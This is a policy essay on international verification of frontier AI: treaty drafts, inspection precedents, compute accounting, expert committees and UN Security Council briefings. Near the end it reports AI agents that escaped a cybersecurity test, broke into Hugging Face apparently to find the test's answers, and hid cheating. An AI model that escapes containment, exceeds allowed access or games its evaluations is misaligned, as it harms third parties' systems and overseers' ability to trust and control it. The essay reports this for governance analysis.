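*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². A technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results and pass them to the United States and China. Under the draft, it "does not filter or withhold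 information from the U.S. and PRC".

Scher and colleagues expect that neither country would rely on someone else's summary for its security. Each would want to do its own verification with its own intelligence services and reach its own judgement. These separate efforts would also provide a backup if the technical body made a mistake. An official who has to pass on everything also can't favour one side by choosing what to leave out, though the paper doesn't stress this advantage.

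The draft restricts what the technical body collects, which limits the secrets it could pass to a rival state. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and they read code and training data under supervision. In a challenge inspection, they pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the body may request copies of a model during and after a monitored training run, and under a literal reading of the no-filter clause, those copies would go to both the United States and China. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex.

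This openness makes more sense under a treaty that stops the race. If neither country may train a larger model, American training code is worth less to China, although it would still be valuable to anyone planning to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but accept the risk because they consider racing more dangerous. An expert body that only examines models would not stop the race. If it passed on everything it learned, the slower developer would catch up, and the faster one would stop admitting experts.

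Other countries would have less access to information under the draft. The executive council, initially just the United States and China, may share relevant sensitive information with states it selects, but the remaining 191 UN members have no equal right to the full file. They might also hesitate to contribute information. If Japan had a tip about a hidden Chinese data centre, it would know the technical body had to forward the tip to Beijing, perhaps with clues about the source. Scher and colleagues cite the "third party rule" in intelligence sharing, under which nobody passes on a secret without the supplier's permission. That rule is hard to reconcile with a body that withholds nothing from two governments.

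### What happened to the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The commission had no intelligence service and few employees of its own. Governments lent it inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it.

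Iraq hid documents and equipment, often moving them shortly before inspectors arrived. In the mid-1990s the commission therefore began working with American, British and Israeli intelligence to intercept the radio traffic of the Iraqi security units it suspected of hiding the material. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings interested governments for reasons unrelated to disarmament. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, said that the United States had taken over the operation and no longer shared the results properly. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also put its own listening equipment in the commission's monitoring system without the commission's knowledge.

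The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and their targets included bases of the security units. Scher and colleagues describe the bombing as a consequence of Iraq's failure to comply with inspections, which was the official reason. But Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation now turned out to be partly true. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and UN weapons inspectors did not return under the Security Council's disarmament mandate until November 2002.

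The commission could hardly have followed Iraq's concealment without the intelligence help. But information flowed in both directions, and the commission didn't control what went out.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The new inspectors were UN employees, came from a wider range of countries and could not take instructions from their governments. Iraqi oil revenue paid for them. Hans Blix, who led the commission, accepted tips from governments but gave them no private information in exchange. Governments therefore probably had less reason to hand over their best material, and Blix later complained that few of the tips led anywhere. His inspectors nevertheless reported in early 2003 that they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the American-led search after the invasion found none either.

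An AI expert body could copy the one-way rule, but it would also need to vet gifts. A national AI institute might donate test software that runs next to an unreleased model, and hidden code in that software could spy for the institute's government, as the antennas in Iraq did for theirs. The body should have its own engineers read any donated code before it runs on a developer's systems.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

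Outsiders could check only one of two sets of cryptographic findings that became public within a week of each other. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* reports that the company had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government beforehand. After publication, anyone with the right training could examine the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre soon concluded that it did not threaten the standards. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the outside reviewers, explained that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to carry it out.

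The other findings concern encryption that people use now. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

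Britain learned of the findings from the United States, which briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and "valid" but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The centre's own public statement, *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*, refers only to the American advisory. At least one private company also heard before the public did. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "We were briefed on something" in a post quoted in LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

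Germany's cybersecurity agency was much less certain. Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades* reports that it relied on "available information", could not rule out that attackers would break existing encryption methods in the foreseeable future, and found the actual risk hard to determine.

| Who | What they seem to have had | What they could verify |
|---|---|---|
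| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own methods and results | Their own findings; neither has said that it checked the other's |
| US government | The companies' disclosure | Probably the mathematics, since the NSA employs many cryptographers |
| Britain | A US briefing | Enough to call the discovery valid, though it hasn't explained how it checked |
| Cloudflare | A briefing of unknown depth | Unknown |
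| Germany | No acknowledged access to the methods | Neither the size of the risk nor its timing |
| The public and most other states | Warnings and advice | Only whether better-informed organisations were acting on them |

Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman said Europe shared the American concerns and assessment. He may have meant little more than that Europe believed the warning. Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a Serbian account of a Politico story, reports that European officials had to judge the risk and reassure the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, wondered whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms, and he expected the key information to arrive late.

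The bare conclusion was still useful, because organisations can replace old encryption without knowing how someone might break it. But they also have to decide how fast to move, and the well-informed parties chose different timetables. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Britain kept 2031 as the target for its highest-priority services, and Whitehouse called that timetable sufficient, though he said those who could move faster should. A finance ministry in a third country can't tell whether the companies are being cautious, have simpler systems to replace, or know something that Britain doesn't.

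The companies had good reasons to withhold their methods. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so a published attack could expose years of stored traffic. Even if the companies named only the algorithm, other laboratories would know which one to attack with their models.

The drawback is that one government, the United States, got a head start of unknown length, and its National Security Agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement suggests they have continued. A foreign government can't tell whether the secrecy mainly gives defenders time or also gives American spies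 an opportunity.

An international expert body could have helped by telling every state which kinds of encryption to replace first, by when, and how confident its experts were. Its cryptographers could have checked the mathematics in a secure room without releasing the method. However, foreign experts would have needed permission from the US government under export controls, and each would have left knowing the method, one of the most valuable secrets in the world.

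### Demonstrating a finding without explaining it

Sometimes experts can prove that an attack works without showing how. This is easy for encryption if the attack is practical. A state creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the experts the public one. If they return the private key, the state knows that they can break that kind of encryption at that key size, but learns nothing else. The method fails when a weakness reduces the computation an attack needs, but not by enough to make the attack practical. Testing the attack on smaller keys proves little, because known methods can break those too.

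The experts in the software-flaw case could similarly prepare ten identical computers running current software. A government's representative picks nine to take apart and examine, types a secret number into the tenth, and seals it. The model then has to break in and read the number. If the experts had weakened one machine in advance, it would have only a one-in-ten chance of being the one tested. After the test, the experts wipe the tenth machine, since its records could reveal the attack.

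A failed break-in would prove little about whether the model has the ability, but a successful one would settle the question. The developer could still argue that ordinary users would not get the same tools.

States might also want to run secret tests of their own. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes how recent chips could allow this through confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves. The developer and the tester would first agree on a program that both can read. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that the tester needs proof that the tested model has the same code and weights as the one in use, because the developer could otherwise submit a harmless substitute.

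According to both works, current chips may not withstand a state's best attackers. Test results can also leak information. A tester allowed unlimited yes-or-no questions could have a program write out an attack and reveal it one bit per answer. A 2,000-byte attack has 16,000 bits, so 16,000 answers would be enough. The expert body would therefore have to approve each test program and cap the number of runs.

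### Checking computing use instead of models

States may also want to know whether a developer or a country has trained a model that it hasn't declared. Counting chips can partly answer this without revealing anything about a model. The Scientific Advisory Board notes that large data centres are hard to hide and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out chips would check for the notification before granting access.

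Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, for example by rerunning a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They then add up the unexplained chip-hours and check whether these would be enough for a secret training run.

A data centre with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages 40% of that in practice, one chip-hour gives roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

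- To rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, inspectors must leave fewer than about 700,000 chip-hours unexplained. That is 1.6% of the total, so the register has to be extremely accurate.
- To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations, they hardly need the register. Even if the whole data centre worked on nothing else, it would reach only about 6 × 10²⁵.

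Inspectors could rule out very large training runs with little more than a chip count, as long as they knew about every data centre, since a developer could otherwise split one run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can send out text for users but not the much larger volume of data that joint training requires. Inspectors could check these limits without reading any code.

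*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But much of the hardware doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested, and they expect that states could get around it until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, though their effectiveness depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are.

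Experts disagree widely about whether and how soon the hardware could work between rival states. According to the Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic estimate is two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. Some states may also object to the simpler checks. The location and size of a data centre can be strategic information, particularly if the military uses it.

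In the software-flaw case, inspectors could tell governments whether the developer had enough unexplained chip-hours to train a second model of the same size. But they might miss a developer that fine-tuned an existing model to attack software, since this could take few enough chip-hours to fit within the 1.6%.

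## Reporting to a committee of interested states

Once the experts have a finding, they need someone to report it to. One option is a committee of interested states, a group of governments that choose to join, oversee the experts and receive their findings. Governments that dislike the idea can stay out, so a committee could start without agreement among all 193 UN members. It would probably work in roughly this order:

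1. A few states sign a founding text, which could be as short as a joint statement.
2. They fund the experts. If one AAL-2 audit a year at each of six developers costs at least $6 million, twenty members would pay at least $300,000 each.
3. They agree on secrecy rules, including who in each government may read what.
4. They set the questions, such as whether any model can find unknown software flaws.
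5. The experts examine the models and deliver their findings.
6. The members decide whether to act, for example by warning their own agencies or pressing the developer, and whether to tell anyone else.

### The committee's rules

The conditions for joining affect how much the committee can learn. If any state can join by signing, the committee will grow quickly, but some members may be unable to store secret documents safely. If members must have a national AI institute, most poor countries can't join. The most valuable condition would be a promise to let the experts examine developers on a member's territory. This would require little of most states, which host no frontier developer, but Britain would have to let the experts examine Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there.

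Members also need to decide whom to send. A commentary in IPS Journal points out that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, works because its members are officials with roughly the same job. AI has no equivalent common role, so one government might send a tester, another a diplomat and a third an intelligence officer, and they would want different things from the same report.

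The voting rule determines how easily members can bury a finding. With 40 members, all of them voting, the numbers are as follows:

| Rule for releasing a report | Members needed to stop it |
|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 1 |
| Everyone but one must agree | 2 |
| Two-thirds must approve | 14 |
| A majority must approve | 20 |
| Released unless two-thirds object | 27 |
| Released unless everyone objects | 40 |

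The commentary recommends the technical body behind the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention as a model. That body can adopt a country assessment even if one member objects, so a country can't block its own assessment. In an AI committee, this rule would prevent a host state from blocking a report on its own developer unless another member also objected. The World Trade Organization goes further and adopts the rulings of its dispute panels unless every member objects, including the winner.

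A state that can't stop a report can still ask for more time. Some delay makes sense in the software-flaw case, because software makers need time to fix the flaws. The committee could limit the delay to, say, 90 days and let only the experts extend it.

States outside the committee have no vote, but the rules could still entitle them to a warning if a finding affects their computers and a chance to reply if a report names them.

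### Oxford's council of states

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written while governments were negotiating the UN AI Panel, sets out detailed rules of this kind. The UN did not adopt the proposed structure, and the proposed panel would only have reviewed research, but an inspecting body could borrow much of the structure.

The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms. Each region would have some of the seats, and by custom the council would include the leading AI countries. A committee of 15 to 20 experts under the council would write an annual report. The Secretary-General's technology office would propose the experts, and the council would approve them. Nobody with a current job or significant income from industry or government could serve, though former employees could. Four working groups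 would support the committee, each of which could include up to three members with industry ties.

The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 members, voted to change it. Any council member could add a footnote of dissent. The council would also have to approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same two-thirds majority.

An early UN draft would have let members of a 40-person advisory committee join the working groups. Morse and colleagues instead kept the council out of the writing. They thought a report would be scientifically credible only if independent experts wrote it, but that governments would take it more seriously if they had some part in it. The separation also shows readers who holds which view, since a government's objection appears in a footnote under its name.

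Fourteen states could not change the experts' text, but they could refuse to approve the report until the experts softened it. The Oxford plan lets working groups publish preliminary drafts first, so the council could not hide the findings completely. Experts who work with secret model information could not publish drafts as freely, so they would need a rule that releases the report to members by default.

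The council could also influence the experts without editing their reports. It would approve their appointments to renewable two-year terms and could make recommendations on the budget. An expert who wanted to be reappointed would have a reason not to annoy the council. A single, longer term would reduce this pressure. The council would meet only three times a year, so a report on the software-flaw case might wait four months for a vote unless the rules allowed emergency meetings.

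### The seismologists who started before the treaty

Governments have set up a similar expert group before, on nuclear testing, where they trusted each other even less. In the 1950s they began to discuss a test ban, but could not agree on whether anyone could reliably detect small underground explosions. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a 1958 plan for a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. The Soviet Union estimated that about 20 ambiguous events a year would still need an inspection, and the United States estimated 100. Nobody built the network. After another expert meeting in 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that the experts needed a permanent group with a mandate from governments.

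In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a global system for detecting seismic events. The group had no power to negotiate a nuclear test ban. Governments appointed the experts, most of them seismologists, and paid for their work. Countries outside the conference, such as Norway and Australia, could take part by invitation. The group's *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament of the Ad Hoc Group* (1984) lists 30 participating states from both sides of the Cold War, including China as an observer. The group adopted its reports by consensus but put the results of national studies in appendices that reflected each country's own views.

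The group divided its data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording only if a state found an event suspicious and asked for it. International data centres would combine the measurements and work out where and when each event had happened.

States kept the final judgement on whether an event was a bomb. *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham 1977), a Canadian member's confidential account, records that the American, British and Soviet experts all wanted national agencies to decide this. The account also shows that the Soviet Union was slow to share information, promising a list of its stations "by the time of the next meeting". An American expert, trying to get some recordings out of the Soviet Union, half-seriously suggested that everyone send samples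 to Basham, who would measure them all the same way. The Soviet expert replied that this would be far too much work for Basham.

Even so, by 1984 one of the group's three experimental data centres was in Moscow, with the others in Stockholm and Washington. In the group's first large test, held that year, 75 stations in 37 countries reported data, mostly on natural earthquakes. A second test followed in 1991 and a third, with 60 countries, in 1995. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, notes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) that the basic design dates from 1978 and that today's monitoring network still uses it. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the network is running.

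Dahlman thinks the official link to the disarmament conference made governments more willing to pay for stations and tests. He also credits the long mandate and stable leadership, with only two chairmen in 20 years. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief from a London non-profit, adds that the group kept the idea of a complete ban alive when few governments wanted one. It could do this partly because its research did not depend on political negotiations.

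AI experts could copy much of this. Models with public weights could serve the purpose that earthquakes did, because institutes in rival countries could run the same tests on them and compare scores without revealing secrets. The two data levels would also suit a committee in which every member gets a short assessment and only a few need the evidence behind it.

However, seismic waves cross borders, so a Norwegian station could record a Soviet test without Soviet consent. An unreleased AI model in California emits no comparable signal. An AI group could therefore agree on excellent methods and still have no frontier model to use them on.

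### The North Korea panel and its replacement

After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, the Security Council set up a panel of experts to monitor whether states were obeying the sanctions on the country. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the panel had eight members appointed by the Secretary-General. It served a Council committee and published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024.

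The Council had to keep renewing the panel's mandate. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour, according to Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The United States had included concessions in its draft, which asked for a confidential midterm report, according to JURIST's *Russia vetoes renewal of UN expert panel monitoring North Korea* (2024), and linked the renewal to wider talks on sanctions, according to the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations' *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal of the 1718 Committee Panel* (2024).

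Russia argued that the panel was no longer doing its job, but it also had an obvious reason to want the panel gone, because the panel had begun to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia. In April, before the mandate expired on the 30th, three of the experts travelled to Ukraine and reportedly identified the remains of a missile that hit Kharkiv as North Korean.

In October 2024, eleven states founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. The UK government's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* lists the members as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries. The team published its first report in May 2025, thirteen months after the panel closed.

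| | UN panel, 2009–2024 | Monitoring team, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A Security Council resolution that any permanent member could refuse to renew | A joint statement that outsiders cannot cancel |
| Who investigates | Eight experts, including Russian and Chinese members | Eleven like-minded governments |
| Access to information | Could ask any UN member; the Council urged all of them to cooperate | Members' own intelligence, public sources and voluntary help |
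| Political pressure on reports | Russia and China could keep findings out | Members may go easy on important trading partners |
| Standing | An official UN body | Some Council members doubt its authority |

Neither body could inspect sites in North Korea. The team can probably publish more about Russia and China than the panel could. *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), an analysis on the website 38 North, explains that the two countries had used their positions to block findings about their own companies. But their experts had also challenged the other experts' evidence, which made any conclusion they accepted more convincing, and the team has nobody in that role.

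MSMT's evidence is also hard to check. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) attributes many claims to an unnamed participating state. One such state put shipments to Russia in 2024 at up to nine million rounds. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The state's figure covers more types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap, but readers can examine only the Centre's estimate, because it is based on public information.

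The MSMT does consider responses from outsiders. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report on North Korean workers abroad, it notified 35 countries and invited them to respond. It included replies that contained new and substantive information. An AI committee could easily do the same for developers and host states.

North Korea called that report illegal, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). It also rejects the UN sanctions themselves, so it would probably have objected to a report from the old panel too. The doubts among Security Council members are more serious. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) suggests that the team could gain credibility by admitting more members and explaining how it works. The eleven governments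 still want the Council to restore the panel, according to the UK FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, so they seem to agree that a UN body would be better.

The team's members can act on its findings even though it has no UN status. In October 2026, the European Union joined the eleven in a statement that highlighted the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

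An AI committee outside the UN would also be safe from a veto, but evidence would be harder to get. Governments can photograph ships from space and collect missile parts from a battlefield without asking anyone. The nearest equivalent in AI is the record an agent leaves on the computers it breaks into. Australia had such records in the Medicare case, though nobody there noticed the break-in at the time. If twenty governments pooled these logs, they might recognise a pattern that none could see alone, and they wouldn't need a developer's consent. They would still learn little about a model that had not yet accessed their systems.

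### Small groups that already exist

The network of national AI institutes is the closest thing to a technical staff for such a committee. It started in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 members tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking skills.

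The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes the work fairly well, since the members mostly compare measurement methods. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, suggest that an international AI agency could host this work globally. Both were involved in the UN advisory body that recommended the UN AI Panel.

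A committee that used the network's staff could start testing quickly, but it would not gain their access to unreleased models. The US and UK institutes examine those models under their own agreements with developers, and would need permission to share what they learn with Kenya or Japan.

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a much smaller arrangement with Beijing, consisting of a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. These two governments have the most power over access to frontier models, but officials on an incident channel learn only what the other government decides to send. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. It would have less reason to report a break-in that Beijing hadn't noticed, or one that affected only Australia.

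Independent experts could make the channel more useful by giving both governments the same account of what a model had done. Both governments would first have to admit the experts, and neither has offered to.

### Objections to a club

The most obvious objection is that a committee without a host state may get no access to frontier systems. People at a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa discussed a coalition of "middle powers" that would set safety rules without the United States or China. One policy adviser there said nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Another participant reported that many people who work on frontier models privately want middle powers to step in. That report is second-hand, its sources are anonymous, and these employees don't decide who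 gets access.

Chesterman and Hall reply that waiting for everyone would mean paralysis. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but don't want either country to delay the start. Their argument works for many of the committee's tasks, since members could agree on test methods, practise on public models, pool incident logs and bargain with developers for access, perhaps using their markets as leverage. But the members couldn't examine an unreleased American model if the US government forbade it.

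If host states join, they may protect their developers. The North Korea team offers some limited evidence on how members behave under pressure. 38 North expected that governments with strong trade links to China might hold back. Japan, South Korea and Australia, all members of the team, trade heavily with China, yet the team's September report placed 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers there, more than in any other country. But China is not a member, and it is easier to expose an outsider than a fellow member's largest company.

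The committee could at least bar a host state from voting on reports about its own developers. The experts could also have the right to tell all members when a government or company had refused a request. A host state might then prefer not to join, so the founders would have to decide how much protection to offer it in exchange for access. It would be reasonable to offer a vote but not a veto, because a veto would leave the other members unable to tell whether the absence of a warning meant that a model was safe.

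The third objection is that states outside the committee bear the same risks as its members. An attack on widely used software works equally well in member and non-member countries. Some developing countries already suspect that safety is a pretext for keeping technology from them, and private warnings among rich states would not reassure them. Chesterman and Hall point out that UN talks have the advantage of giving every country a seat.

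The committee could reduce the problem by accepting a duty to warn any state that faces serious harm, including non-members. It could also invite observers, as the seismologists did, and waive fees for poor countries. A warning doesn't help much if the state receiving it can't act on it, so members might have to pay for technical help too. Non-members would still have no say in which models the experts examine or how much risk is acceptable.

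### The software-flaw case in the committee

Suppose the committee has twenty members, including Britain but not the United States or China. An American developer has let the experts test its unreleased model, but now objects that their tools gave the model too much help.

The experts tell the affected software makers first, because only they can fix the flaws. They then send all twenty members a short assessment that includes the developer's objection. Three members with strong testing teams ask for the evidence, which includes the attacks. At the invented 2% yearly chance of a leak per government, the chance that at least one of the three leaks the attacks within a year is about 6%. If all twenty members had them, it would be about 33%.

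The three teams rerun the tests in a secure room, with and without the tools the developer complains about. If the model succeeds without those tools, the other seventeen members have good reason to believe the experts even though they haven't seen the attacks. If it succeeds only with expert help, the danger is smaller but still serious, since criminals can hire experts. The members can then take vulnerable systems offline, postpone purchases of the model and ask the developer to delay its release. Only a member with legal power over the developer can order a delay.

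The United States could end the examination with an export order like the one in June. Committee membership might make it less likely to do so, because it would receive the findings and could question the experts. But it would also have a claim to the evidence, and some members would worry that the National Security Agency might use the flaws before the software makers fixed them. To address this, the committee could send working attacks only to the software makers and let governments, including the United States, examine the attacks in the secure room.

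That leaves 173 UN members outside the committee. A detailed warning to all of them would almost certainly become public, and attackers would start looking for the same flaws. If the committee waits for the fixes before warning them, its members get several weeks to protect their most important systems while everyone else remains exposed. A reasonable compromise would be to tell every country early which systems to disconnect or watch closely, without describing the flaws. Even that might give attackers a hint, so the experts would have to judge each time whether the warning would help defenders more than attackers.

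## Public testimony and published assessments

Experts can report in public by speaking, for example at an open meeting of the Security Council, or by publishing a written assessment. Unlike a committee, they don't have to decide which outsiders to warn, because a public warning reaches every government at once, but it also reaches journalists, rival scientists and criminals.

A witness can respond to last week's events and doesn't need anyone to approve the wording. But speaking time is short, and at Council meetings, unlike hearings, guests and members deliver statements and nobody has to answer questions. A written assessment can set out its methods, sources and disagreements so that readers can check each step, but it takes longer and gives more people a chance to soften it.

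Either way, people the experts would never have thought to consult can test the claim. If the experts in the software-flaw case published their success counts and a list of attempts, a statistician in Brazil might notice that they had counted one flaw twice. Openness also makes findings harder to suppress. In April 2014, governments negotiating the summary of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, and several of its authors discussed the deletion in a journal.

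The drawback of publicity is that the experts must leave out anything an attacker could use, which is often their best evidence. Developers also become more guarded. In September 2026, when AI companies were warning about their own products, Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said they should first have to answer "if you have disclosed this, what are you doing about it?", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out relieving the companies of liability. After such statements, company lawyers would probably advise disclosing less.

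### The Council's first three open meetings

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the few companies racing to sell AI could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems, according to Lederer's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*. He asked for better ways to test systems for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws. Zeng Yi, who co-directs a Chinese-British research centre on AI ethics, also spoke. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* reports that Guterres backed calls for a new UN body modelled on the nuclear agency, the civil aviation organisation or the IPCC.

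In December 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second meeting. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke mostly about the benefits of open models. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the Council that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models 650 million times. He asked governments to help train a free, shared model in several regions and to keep regulation from hindering open ones, requests that suited his employer. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University asked for public investment and a multilateral research institute that would also set norms for responsible development.

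LeCun also said that current AI systems "cannot really reason and plan" and that nothing showed they were much more dangerous than search engines and textbooks. Anyone can compare these public statements with later events. The claim about planning now looks wrong, because less than two years later OpenAI's agents broke into another company over several days.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the third meeting in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Yoshua Bengio said that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. He asked for technology that would let rival countries verify agreements on AI, and for governments to have "substantial visibility" into AI development. His evidence came from the *International AI Safety Report*, which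 was already public. Yejin Choi of Stanford wanted smaller models that poorer countries could afford to build, as well as shared public data and computing power.

The clearest institutional result of these years was the UN AI Panel, which the General Assembly had promised in the Global Digital Compact. Testimony at the Council may have helped create it, but other UN bodies had also been working on the idea.

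### The Hugging Face breach

Witnesses at the fourth meeting could discuss a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an internal cybersecurity test, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline records about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or one every 25 seconds on average. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes code packages for the programming language Ruby. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

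Outsiders know an unusual amount about the July breach because both companies had records of it. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it without waiting for a regulator, whereas Australia's Medicare agency had failed to notice an attack in June. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did on its servers. But only OpenAI had the agents' instructions, training history and any reasoning they wrote down, which investigators would need to explain why the agents attacked.

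### The session of 23 September 2026

France convened the fourth meeting during the General Assembly's high-level week. According to Stanciuc, who cites Security Council Report, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and Sam Altman spoke in the chamber, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report describe the statements in detail.

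| Briefer | What he knew from inside access | What he said that was already public | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, UN AI Panel | Nothing, in the reported remarks | Agents had escaped containment, attacked other systems and hidden their cheating | A common definition of AI incidents; shared reporting; licensing of frontier AI |
| Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI had once slowed development by itself over safety concerns | General warnings about loss of control and concentrated power | Standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
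| Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes most of the code at Anthropic; progress there informs his forecasts | A biology discovery the company had announced; the risks of misuse and loss of control | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests; incident notification |
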